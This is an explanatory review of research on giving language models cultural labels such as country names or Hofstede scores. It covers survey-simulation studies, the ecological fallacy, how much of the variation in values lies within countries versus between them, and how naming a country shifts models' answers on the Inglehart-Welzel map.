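# Cultural labels in AI prompts and user profiles: do they improve answers or entrench stereotypes?

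## What a cultural label is and how it reaches a model

A cultural label is an explicit category, such as a country, an ethnicity, a religion or a score on a scale of national culture, that someone gives an AI system as context. Companies use labels to adapt chatbots to local users, and researchers use them to simulate survey respondents where fieldwork is slow and expensive. Labels are meant to make answers fit people better, but they may lead the system to rely on a stereotype, meaning a belief about a category that is applied to every member regardless of any information about the individual.

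A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions. The text it receives is its prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. A persona is a description of a real or invented person that the model should adopt or take into account. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so that the effect remains even when the prompt contains no instruction. Cultural prompting means putting a cultural label in the prompt to shift the answers towards a group.

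In this invented example, a user writes, "My manager has invited me to dinner on Friday and I don't want to go. How should I say no?" With no label, a model might suggest thanking the manager and saying "I can't make it", without giving a reason. With the added line "the user is from Japan", the model might suggest apologizing and vaguely mentioning another commitment, without refusing outright.

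That line could instead contain six numbers: power distance 54, individualism 62, achievement 95, uncertainty avoidance 92, long-term orientation 100, indulgence 42. These are Japan's scores in The Culture Factor's *Country comparison tool*, on scales of national culture that go back to the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It is harder to guess what a model would do with these scores. The Culture Factor describes 54 as only "borderline hierarchical" and 62 as a sign of individualism, so a model that interpreted the scores this way could give blunter advice than one given only the country's name.

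Answers also reflect particular cultural values when the prompt has no cultural label. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's models, when given no label, produce answers that resemble the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### Countries, demographic groups and scores

Even a country label, which looks like the simplest kind, covers different people depending on how it is worded. Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as an average human being born and living in a given country, for each of 107 countries and territories. That wording leaves out a Japanese engineer in Berlin and a Brazilian who grew up in Nagoya.

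Prompts can label demographic attributes such as race or gender in several ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the prompts in 47 papers by how they introduce the persona and how they signal the group, with three options for each and so nine combinations. Researchers introduce the persona directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through a short mock interview in which the interviewee states a gender and a race. They signal the group with ordinary words, with a category and its value ("a person of gender female") or with only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". In the five open models tested, the interview format and the surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of real people. Two studies can therefore use the same label but prompt their models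 quite differently.

A dimension score places a country on a scale such as individualism or power distance, and researchers compute it by averaging survey answers. Scores have a practical attraction, which is that a program can do arithmetic with them. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, use this to get away from fixed labels, on the grounds that people draw on several cultures and shift their style during a conversation. Their system stores a profile of six Hofstede scores for each country and starts by picking the few countries whose communication style best fits the user's first message. At each later turn it estimates two things for every country *i* on the list: how probable that background seems from the conversation so far (π), and how well the latest message fits it (ℓ). The country's weight is then

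q_i = π_i ℓ_i / Σ_j π_j ℓ_j

The system averages the profiles using these weights, and blends the result with a style estimate that it takes directly from the user's messages:

final profile = (1 − λ) × weighted average + λ × direct estimate

If Japan, with a power distance of 54, has a weight of 0.75 and Australia, with 38, has a weight of 0.25, the weighted average is 50. If the score estimated from the user's own messages is 30 and λ is 0.5, the system uses 40. The user's messages can therefore revise the estimate based on the label, although national averages still account for half of the result.

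### Speaking as, speaking to, predicting

A game designer may use a cultural label to have a model speak *as* a Japanese manager, while an assistant app may use one to help the model speak *to* a user from Japan. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first use role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and the second personalization, where it belongs to the user. According to *AI YOU Town* (2026), role-playing models tend to drift out of character over a long exchange, while personalization suffers because the signals about the user are sparse and noisy.

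Predicting what members of a group would answer is another separate task. In "silicon sampling", a researcher gives a model the demographic profile of a survey respondent and collects the model's answer in place of a human one. The prompt's wording can make this look like role-playing. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, asked models both to be the person and to predict how the person would respond. Silicon sampling is still prediction because a simulated respondent has to match real answers, whereas a character only has to be convincing and advice has to help somebody.

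So a good result in one task is weak evidence about another. Tao and colleagues caution in their own work that although people's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested something close to that assumption. They built 132 scenarios by pairing 12 countries with 11 topics, such as Nigeria with health. For each of 56 values, they asked a model whether it agreed with the value, and separately asked it to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In the Nigerian health scenario, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power but chose the action that exercised it. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent model in the study, yet its choices contradicted its statements in about 15% of cases. Its consistency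 also varied by country, from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines, where 1 is a perfect match.

The problem is not limited to models, because people's general values also don't reliably match their priorities in concrete situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared the two among more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. General values questionnaires captured participants' priorities in concrete situations only weakly, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to the next.

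When a model answers a user, it also has to judge whether a prediction about a culture fits that user's situation. A model might correctly predict that most people in Japan would turn down a dinner invitation indirectly, but the user may have just joined a firm in Rotterdam and be asking because the indirect way keeps failing there.

### The surveys, and what a correlation means

Prediction is the easiest of these jobs to check, because large surveys already contain people's real answers. Two of these surveys supply much of the evidence on cultural labels. One is the World Values Survey, which asks about matters like trust in others, immigration, gender equality and support for democracy. It has collected answers in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to *World Values Survey (WVS)* from the University of Michigan's Center for Political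 Studies. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the total at over 450,000 respondents.

The European Social Survey began in 2001 and covers more than thirty nations. It draws a new sample every two years, traditionally for face-to-face interviews, and sometimes changes its questions. For the twelfth round, it reworded every item in its scale of human values and cut the scale from 21 items to 20, according to FORS (2026), a Swiss social science centre. Several studies of language models use the eleventh round. A shift in values between that round and the twelfth could therefore come partly from the new wording.

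Studies often report how well a model does as a correlation, usually Pearson's *r*. Take pairs of numbers, *x* from the survey and *y* from the model, and write x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the model's numbers tend to be above their average wherever the survey's numbers are above theirs, but it does not measure whether the two sets of numbers are equal. If three countries average 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point question about trust, and a model gives 7, 7.5 and 8, *r* is exactly 1. Yet every answer is at least two points too high, and the gaps between countries are half their real size.

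The correlation also depends on whether countries or individuals are compared. Wang's experiment compared each country's real average on a question with the average of the model's answers for respondents from that country. The median correlation across questions was −0.03 when the model was given only gender, age and birth year, and 0.52 when the country's name was added. When individuals were compared instead, the match was negligible in every condition.

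In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found the same split with much richer profiles. They built 14,000 personas, each from one real respondent's attributes, including personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile and 0.28 with the answer of the actual person behind it. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. The 0.28 looks worse than it is, because real respondents' answers correlate only 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile, which is roughly the best anyone could do for individuals from the profile alone.

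### How a label gets to the model

The most deliberate route is an instruction from the developer, typically in the system prompt. Developers may also limit what the model can change when it adapts to a culture. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. This rule constrains a history lesson much more than advice about a dinner invitation, where the answer is mostly a matter of tone.

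A label can also be stored in a user's profile, or in the "memory" that some chatbots keep about a user between conversations. The user may have entered it months earlier for an unrelated purpose. Users can also state a label directly in the conversation, or hint at it through their dialect and the things they ask about. A label that the model assigns from such hints, or from a name, is an inferred label, and the user may never learn of it.

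*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these routes for race and gender in the United States, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. One version of a prompt included a memory line stating that the user was a Black male, while another included a memory line giving only the name Tyrone. Other versions placed an earlier conversation with a Black user before the question, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. For every prompt, the researchers measured how far the answer shifted from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues.

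The type of cue, such as a name or dialect, affected the answers more than the group it indicated. The shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while those for the same group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. Names and explicit descriptions shifted the answers in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other cues, and dialect at only 0.49, though dialect changes the words of the question as well as signalling a group.

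Training data is the least visible route because it leaves no line in the prompt that a user could find and delete. A developer can fine-tune a model on a country's survey answers, on conversations and ratings from its residents, or on text that another model wrote while playing a member of the group. Yao and colleagues point out that this last kind of data reflects a simulation and may pass on the simulation's stereotypes.

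Adapting a model to a culture may also fail to make it reflect that culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) used World Values Survey data to adapt a Llama model to one culture at a time, then tested each version on judging offensive language across cultures. The versions did not show the expected pattern of doing best on the culture they were trained for.

### The case for labels

Yao and colleagues make a good case for using labels. A single standard for the whole world ignores systematic differences between communities, while full personalization needs a lot of data about each user, which is costly to collect. Individual preferences also can't settle every question, because whether a refusal is polite depends partly on what the other person expects. Cultural communities offer a middle level between a universal standard and full personalization, and a label can identify one with little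 data about the user.

For that to justify labelling a particular user, four premises have to hold.

1. Group membership tells us something useful about the person.
2. Naming the group moves the output towards that group, and does so because of the group named.
3. The model's picture of the group matches what its members report.
4. An answer closer to the group suits the person better.

Country membership can be informative on average but nearly useless for understanding one employee. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* describes maps of the scores as "rough 'climate maps' of culture" and notes a good deal of variation within countries.

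The premise that naming a user's cultural group changes a model's answer is a causal claim. If adding "the user is from Japan" to a prompt makes the advice more indirect, the word "Japan" may have caused the change, or any mention of a foreign country might have had the same effect. One way to check is to name the wrong country and see whether the answer changes as that country's survey data would predict.

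Even an effect specific to Japan could make an answer worse. The model may have learned how travel guides and business manuals describe Japanese offices, and people who work in those offices might describe them differently. Surveys can reveal such a mismatch, at least on the questions they include.

The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey are less useful for judging the premise that a closer answer suits the person better, since neither includes a question about whether a piece of advice helped the respondent. The employee with the dinner invitation needs this premise to hold, though a researcher who only wants to estimate a country's average does not.

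## What a country's average says about one person

Psychologists and management scholars were arguing about whether you can learn anything useful about a person from their nationality long before AI prompts existed. Much of that argument concerns Geert Hofstede's country scores.

### How Hofstede built the scores

Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its staff in more than 70 countries about their work and collected roughly 116,000 questionnaires. Nobody had designed the survey to study culture. Hofstede, who worked for IBM at the time, took the 40 countries with the most respondents and averaged the answers to each question within each country. He then looked for sets of questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries. Each set became a dimension, scored from about 0 to 100.

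The individualism scores came from questions about what employees wanted from a job. According to *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025), a country counted as individualist if its employees stressed personal time, freedom in how they worked and challenging tasks. It counted as collectivist if they stressed chances to develop skills, good physical working conditions and the full use of their skills. The connection between wanting good working conditions and being collectivist isn't obvious, and this kind of criticism helped bring about a later revision of the scores.

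Hofstede averaged each country's survey answers before looking for patterns, so his dimensions describe how countries differ. Answers that correlate across countries do not necessarily correlate among people within a country.

He published four dimensions in 1980. A team led by the psychologist Michael Harris Bond later contributed long-term orientation, using a questionnaire that drew on the advice of Chinese academics. Michael Minkov, who became a close collaborator of Hofstede's, contributed indulgence, using World Values Survey data. The website of Geert Hofstede explains the six roughly as follows:

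- **Individualism** is the extent to which people feel independent, as opposed to being interdependent members of larger wholes.
- **Power distance** is the extent to which the less powerful members of organizations and families accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- **Masculinity**, which The Culture Factor now calls motivation towards achievement and success, is high where people prize toughness and winning, and low where they sympathize with the underdog.
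- **Uncertainty avoidance** concerns anxiety in the face of the unknown and a wish for fixed habits. It is different from avoiding risks.
- **Long-term orientation** is high where people see the world as changing and prepare for the future, and low where they take the past as a moral guide.
- **Indulgence** is high where people think it good to follow their impulses, and low where they regard duty as the normal state of life.

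The scores are useful only for comparing countries, and The Culture Factor calls a score without a comparison "meaningless". Its *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a country that scores 43 for individualism, which is more individualistic than a country with 28 and less so than one with 64. A prompt that supplies only "individualism 62" omits the comparison.

### Rival scores

Countries now have at least two published scores for individualism. In October 2023 The Culture Factor replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation with newer ones by Minkov and colleagues, which draw on a 2015 survey and the World Values Survey. Komisarof and Akaliyski report a high correlation of 0.75 between the old and new individualism scores across 58 countries, but some countries' positions changed a lot. East Asian countries shifted to the middle of the scale or beyond it, close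 to the United States. Many people saw a contrast between East and West in the old scores, while the new ones run from north to south, with northwestern Europe at the individualist end.

*Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, a post on the website that Hofstede's son Gert Jan maintains, criticizes the new scores for making Japan more individualistic than the United States, which few observers would accept. The post treats Minkov's individualism as a different concept with the same name. The Culture Factor suggests that the old American score may have been too high because IBM's sample was mostly white, and that rising inequality may also have lowered the score since. A developer who writes "individualism" in a prompt has to choose between two websites that rank Japan and the United States in opposite orders.

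Minkov has also rejected much of the rest of the model. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2021) kept closely to the original method, with large samples from many nations, but found neither uncertainty avoidance nor masculinity. They blame the logic of the two dimensions, not the data. Minkov also merges power distance with individualism because he finds them statistically indistinguishable. If he is right, a prompt listing all six of Japan's scores contains two for dimensions that aren't coherent and a third that largely repeats individualism.

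One alternative, developed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compares countries on autonomy against embeddedness in the group, and on egalitarianism against hierarchy. Another, the leadership research project GLOBE, surveyed managers in 62 societies and measures collectivism in institutions separately from collectivism in close groups such as families.

These systems agree fairly well about countries. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues re-examined Hofstede's individualism scores because of growing doubts about their validity, and built a new index for 102 countries and territories. In their *Online Supplementary Materials*, Hofstede's scores correlate across 37 countries at 0.79 with Schwartz's autonomy measure, 0.74 with Minkov's individualism and 0.71 with GLOBE's. The other three correlate with one another somewhat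 more strongly, at between 0.81 and 0.87. Researchers who asked different people different questions have repeatedly ranked countries in a similar order, which would be unlikely if the differences were not real.

### The ecological fallacy

Even a real difference between countries may reveal little about the individual people in them. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a property of individuals from a property of their group. "Ecological" is an old statistical term for data about areas or groups.

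The standard demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare birthplace and illiteracy. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against about 3% of the native-born, which gives a small positive correlation of 0.12 among individuals. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.53. States with more immigrants generally had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle in states where most of the native-born could read. Someone with only the state figures could easily have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

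A state's percentages of immigrants and illiterate residents don't show how many people are both. If 10% of a state's residents are immigrants and 5% are illiterate, the illiterate residents might all be immigrants, or none of them might be.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_e is the correlation across areas (weighted by population), and r_w is the average correlation among people who live in the same area. η_X² is the share of the variation in X that lies between areas, and η_Y² is the same share for Y.

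Suppose X and Y are two attitudes, and 4% of the variation in each lies between countries. The formula then multiplies the country-level correlation by 0.04 and the correlation among people in the same country by 0.96. Even a correlation of 0.8 across countries adds only about 0.03 to the correlation across individuals.

A group can also have a property that none of its members has. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) repeats Schwartz's example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its members are very decisive people who disagree.

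A country's average can still be evidence about one person. If the people of a country resembled one another closely, its average would be a good guess about any of them. How useful the average is therefore depends largely on how much of the variation among people lies between countries rather than within them.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean, and it splits into a part between countries and a part within them. Country would explain 100% of the variance if all Brazilians gave one answer and all Norwegians another, and none of it if both countries had the same average.

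Hofstede estimated that country explained 4.2% of the variance in his IBM data. McSweeney cites this figure and a lower one from Oyserman and colleagues, who reviewed English-language cross-national research on individualism and collectivism. They found that country explained 1.2% of the variance in individuals' scores for individualism. Gerhart and Fang recalculated Hofstede's data and also got a small share, which McSweeney gives as roughly 2% to 4%.

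In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that had measured Hofstede's four original dimensions. They found that 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries, about four to five times Hofstede's 4.2%. They still conclude that country is a poor stand-in for culture, because about 80% of the variance is within countries.

Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from what each study counted as one observation. Hofstede's percentage refers to individuals' answers. Taras and colleagues had only sample averages, such as the mean score of a group of managers in one country. Averaging removes most of the differences between the people in a sample before any comparison between countries.

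Suppose 4% of all variance lies between countries, 16% between different kinds of samples within a country, and 80% between people in the same sample. If we compare sample averages of 200 people each instead of individuals, the 80% shrinks to 80/200 = 0.4%, and country's share rises from 4% to 4 / (4 + 16 + 0.4), or about 20%. Both figures could therefore be correct, but 4% would be the right one for guessing about a single user.

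Measurement error, by contrast, makes country look less important than it is. People misread questions or answer according to their mood that day. This noise counts as variation within countries, but mostly cancels out of a country's average. It can be corrected for by dividing the observed between-country share by the measure's reliability, meaning the proportion of its variance that is not noise. If half the variance in a single survey answer were noise, Hofstede's 4.2% would become 8.4%, which still leaves more than nine-tenths of the real variation within countries. Taras and colleagues could not make this correction because most of the studies had not reported reliability. That matters less for sample averages, where much of the noise has already cancelled out.

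Hofstede's 4.2% also depends on who his respondents were. Surveying only IBM employees made the national samples easier to compare, but it removed many of the differences in job and education within each country, so the figure could be too high for whole populations. It could instead be too low, because people who take jobs at an American computer firm may be unusually alike across countries.

### Two people from two countries

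An example with two strangers from different countries makes these percentages easier to picture. It assumes that scores on some value follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each country, with the same spread in every country. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical score lies from the mean, is set to 1 for the whole population. The two countries' averages are two between-country standard deviations apart, for example one above the world average and one below it. This gap is wider than the gap between most pairs of countries.

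If country explains 20% of the variance, the steps are as follows.

1. The standard deviation between countries is √0.20 = 0.447, so the two averages are 2 × 0.447 = 0.894 apart.
2. The variance within each country is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.
3. Draw one person at random from each country and subtract the lower country's person from the higher country's. The difference has a mean of 0.894 and a variance of 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, so its standard deviation is 1.265.
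4. The person from the lower-scoring country has the higher score whenever this difference is below zero. Zero is 0.894 / 1.265 = 0.707 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution has about 24% of its area below that point.

With Hofstede's 4.2%, the averages are 0.410 apart, and the difference between two people's scores, one from each country, has a standard deviation of 1.384. Zero is 0.296 standard deviations below the mean difference, so the person from the lower-scoring country scores higher about 38% of the time. With the 1.2% from Oyserman and colleagues, the figure is about 44%, compared with 50% if country made no difference to scores.

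If an assistant assumed that a user from the "individualist" country was more individualist than a user from the other country, it would be wrong for one pair of users in four on the most generous figure, and for almost two in five on Hofstede's. It would be wrong more often for most pairs of countries, because their averages are closer together.

Knowing someone's country also makes a guess about that person only slightly more accurate. The typical error is 1 standard deviation without that information. Knowing the country reduces the error by about 11% on the 20% figure (√0.80 = 0.894) or about 2% on the 4.2% figure (√0.958 = 0.979). A company with millions of users might value even a 2% reduction, though a particular user would be unlikely to notice it.

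### The case that countries differ more than this

Some researchers see large national differences in similar surveys. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, political scientists known for a world map of cultural values, wrote in 2010 that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". The ellipse they drew on the map to show the average standard deviation within a country covered only a tiny part of it.

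Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt dispute this for Europe in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*. They used European Social Survey data from 61,299 people in 33 countries, who had read 21 short descriptions of a person and rated how much each resembled them. The researchers sorted respondents into types by their whole pattern of answers instead of averaging by country. They found six types, all of them present in every country. The largest type, with 38% of respondents, had no strong preference for any value. In their analysis, countries differ because they contain the same types in different proportions.

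Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of topic. Inglehart and Welzel's map relies heavily on questions about religion, authority and sexual morality, on which countries differ widely. Schwartz's questions cover broader aims, such as security, independence and helping others, which most people everywhere consider important. The European results also don't directly compare countries such as Sweden and Pakistan.

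Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measure values in different ways. The datasets covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Value Survey samples from 62 countries, with almost 170,000 people in total. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. In their view, this refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

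Only conformity values, which in Schwartz's scheme include politeness, obedience and not upsetting other people, showed a pattern that would fit a culture whose members share one outlook. This is a point in favour of labels for the employee with the unwanted dinner invitation, since turning down a manager is largely a question of politeness and deference. The employee's country could be more informative there than it would be for advice about choosing a hobby.

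Another reason surveys may understate national differences is that people who rate themselves often compare themselves with the people around them. Psychologists call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. If people in one office typically arrive at meetings two minutes late and people in another arrive fifteen minutes late, someone who is usually five minutes late would feel unpunctual in the first office and punctual in the second. If everyone answers this way, the two offices may give themselves the same average rating for punctuality despite behaving quite differently. The effect in essence subtracts the local average from each answer, which shrinks the differences between groups and leaves those within groups intact.

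Fischer and Schwartz tested this explanation for their results and ruled it out, along with the possibility that people in different countries use rating scales differently. The effect is probably a bigger problem for questions like "How punctual are you?" than for questions about which aims matter most in life, because it is hard for people to judge their own punctuality without comparing themselves to somebody. Asking people to rate a typical compatriot instead avoids the comparison with neighbours but may lead them to repeat a stereotype.

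### What the scores are for

McSweeney had already attacked Hofstede's model in a 2002 article, and Hofstede (2002) replied in the same journal that year with *Dimensions do not exist*, in which he partly agrees with his critics. He used to begin courses by writing in large letters that culture doesn't exist. He argues that dimensions are constructs, which people invent to help them understand behaviour, as physicists infer forces from the movement of objects. People should keep a construct only as long as it helps them explain and predict things. He also accepts that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but finds them "better than nothing" because researchers seldom have data on any others.

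Hofstede's main evidence is that the scores predict other facts about countries. By 2001 he counted more than 400 significant correlations between the scores and outside measures such as national wealth, income inequality and the share of a rich country's budget spent on development aid. The main national differences also appeared again when he taught at a business school in Lausanne and gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who had no connection with IBM. All of them answered in English, so translation could not have produced the differences.

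This is a good defence of the scores as descriptions of countries, and the agreement with Schwartz and GLOBE supports it. It is a much weaker defence of using the scores to describe a user, because Robinson's formula shows that there can be hundreds of strong correlations across countries and almost no correlation across people.

Hofstede and Minkov wrote in 2011 that Hofstede's dimensions were "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", and GLOBE's researchers have issued a similar warning. The management scholars Brewer and Venaik argue that both ignore their own warnings when they define their dimensions and discuss their findings. McSweeney agrees, and doubts that the work would have attracted so many managers and academics if readers had not taken it to describe individuals. The criticism is plausible because definitions such as "the extent to which people feel independent" sound like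 descriptions of individuals.

Beyond the ecological fallacy, McSweeney objects that Hofstede and many of his followers treat national culture as the cause of what individuals do, and practically the only one. The questionnaires cannot support that because they contain no observations of behaviour. He retells how a Daimler-Chrysler chairman decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India, on the grounds that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" do not go together. The manager was a Buddhist with an American MBA, and most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

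Hofstede rejects the accusation that he recognizes only one cause. He writes that economic, political or institutional factors often explain more than culture does, and that correlations with his scores do not show what causes what. The chairman did not apply this caution, and an assistant could make the same kind of mistake if it had a label for the user and asked nothing else.

Other labels might predict a person's values better than country does. Taras and colleagues found that seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. For masculinity, country accounted for more, 18.5% against 12.8%. They think a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. These figures also come from sample averages, so they overstate how well occupation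 predicts one lawyer's values. Still, if a user's profile can include only one fact, nationality may not be the best choice.

The Culture Factor accepts that not everyone reflects their country's culture, but argues that a country's score is still meaningful because everyone there grew up in that culture. As a claim about people's values, this conflicts with the variance figures, because values would vary less within countries if a shared upbringing had made them alike.

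A country's average is more convincing as a claim about people's surroundings than about any one person. Schwartz regards culture as external to individuals, consisting of the expectations and pressures they meet in schools, laws and workplaces, whether or not they approve of them. Hofstede had something similar in mind when he wrote that cultures "are not king-size individuals" (quoted in Komisarof and Akaliyski). An office can have a norm of refusing requests indirectly even if half the staff privately find it tiresome. So the fact that country explains only a small share of the variation in personal values is not evidence against culture in this sense.

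A person's country is an excellent guide to some things that values surveys leave out. McSweeney gives the example of which side of the road people drive on in Germany, although he denies that national values explain such uniformity. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values, and accept that country may be the best available proxy for language and customs.

For advice about the dinner invitation, "the user is from Japan" is weak evidence of what the user values. It may be better evidence of what a manager expects, but only if the manager works in Japan.

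## Whether naming a country moves answers towards that country

The best argument for labels is that every model has a default profile, the pattern of answers it gives without a label, and that profile resembles some populations much more than others. If a developer who distrusts national averages leaves the label out, the model will still suggest something to the employee with the unwanted dinner invitation, and its suggestion will suit some offices better than others.

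### The cultural map

Much of the evidence on default profiles comes from Inglehart and Welzel's world map of values. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular ones.

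A country's place on the map depends on ten survey questions. They ask, for example, how important God is to the respondent, whether abortion can be justified and whether most people can be trusted. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in three steps:

1. They put the questions on a common scale by subtracting the average answer from each response and dividing by the standard deviation.
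2. They ran a principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The two best sums, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, are the map's axes.
3. They calculated both sums for every respondent, rescaled them and averaged them by country.

They then asked each model the same ten questions and applied the weights from the human data, which gave the model a point on the map. If a model lands at (x_m, y_m) and a country at (x_c, y_c), the distance between them is

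d = √[ (x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)² ]

The two axes capture 39% of the variation in individuals' answers. Inglehart put the figure for variation among societies at 71%, as quoted in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), so the map describes countries better than it describes the people in them. The two figures come from different analyses, but averaging answers within each country should produce a gap in this direction, as it did with Hofstede's scores.

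### Where models stand without a label

When the prompt told GPT-4o only to answer as an average human being, its answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Jordan was also the country furthest from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. All the OpenAI models in the study, released between 2020 and 2024, leaned towards self-expression values. They varied more on the other axis, with no trend over time.

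In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with five models that anyone can download. Like OpenAI's commercial models, these clustered at the self-expression end. The exact position varies between models. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4, answering as a typical person, fell among the Catholic countries of Europe.

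Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the lean came from prompting in English, from unbalanced training text or from the values of developers in the United States. Results from two models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek count against the last explanation, at least as a complete one. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave both models Hofstede's questionnaire in English and in Chinese, with no label, an American label and a Chinese one. Both models scored closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations. GPT-4, an American model, scored closer to China when asked in English without a label, so a model's country of origin seems to be a poor guide to its default profile.

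### What a country's name changes

Naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71% of the 107 countries and territories, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4-turbo for 81%. The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, and by slightly more for the other two. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

The share of countries that improved is a poor measure of how well a label works. GPT-3, the oldest model, improved for 80% of countries, more than GPT-4o did. But its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, because most of its improvements were small.

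Naming the country moved GPT-4o's answers much further from those of some countries. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48. Some losses are to be expected when a country already matches the default answers, because it has almost no room to improve, but these are large. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default answers weren't close to begin with.

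Eren and colleagues got similar benefits from a simpler label, a line telling the model that it is a citizen of the country. Across five models, it reduced the average distance by between 29% (Llama 4) and 56% (Llama 3.3). They then used a program called DSPy to search for a better instruction. It used a language model to generate candidates, scored each by the resulting distance on the map, and kept the best. The researchers ran this search on 80% of the countries at a time and tested the winning instruction on the rest.

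The best version of the method beat the plain label for four of the five models, all except Llama 3.3. For Llama 4, the average distance was 2.82 without a label, 2.01 with the plain label and 0.82 with the optimized instruction. When a small model proposed the instructions, the results were often worse than with the plain label.

Llama 4's result suggests that a model given only a country's name can leave much of what it has learned about that country unused. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They found that models often give English-centric answers even when writing in another language, and that stating the cultural context makes the answers significantly more local.

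Part of the improvement may come from an instruction that pushes every answer towards survival values, whichever country the prompt names. Many countries lie in roughly that direction from the default profiles, so this would reduce the average distance without using any knowledge of the particular country. The search could have favoured such an instruction, because it was rewarded for reducing distance on the same ten questions that supplied the final score. It therefore matters what happens when the prompt names the wrong country.

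### More questions, more languages

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in eleven languages. Each language stood for one country, except Arabic, which stood for Egypt or a group of Arab countries. This also let them test whether the language of the prompt could have the same effect as naming a country.

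It mostly could not. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports how well the models' answers correlated with people's across countries, averaged over models and questions:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answer as a person of that nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answer as a person of that nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

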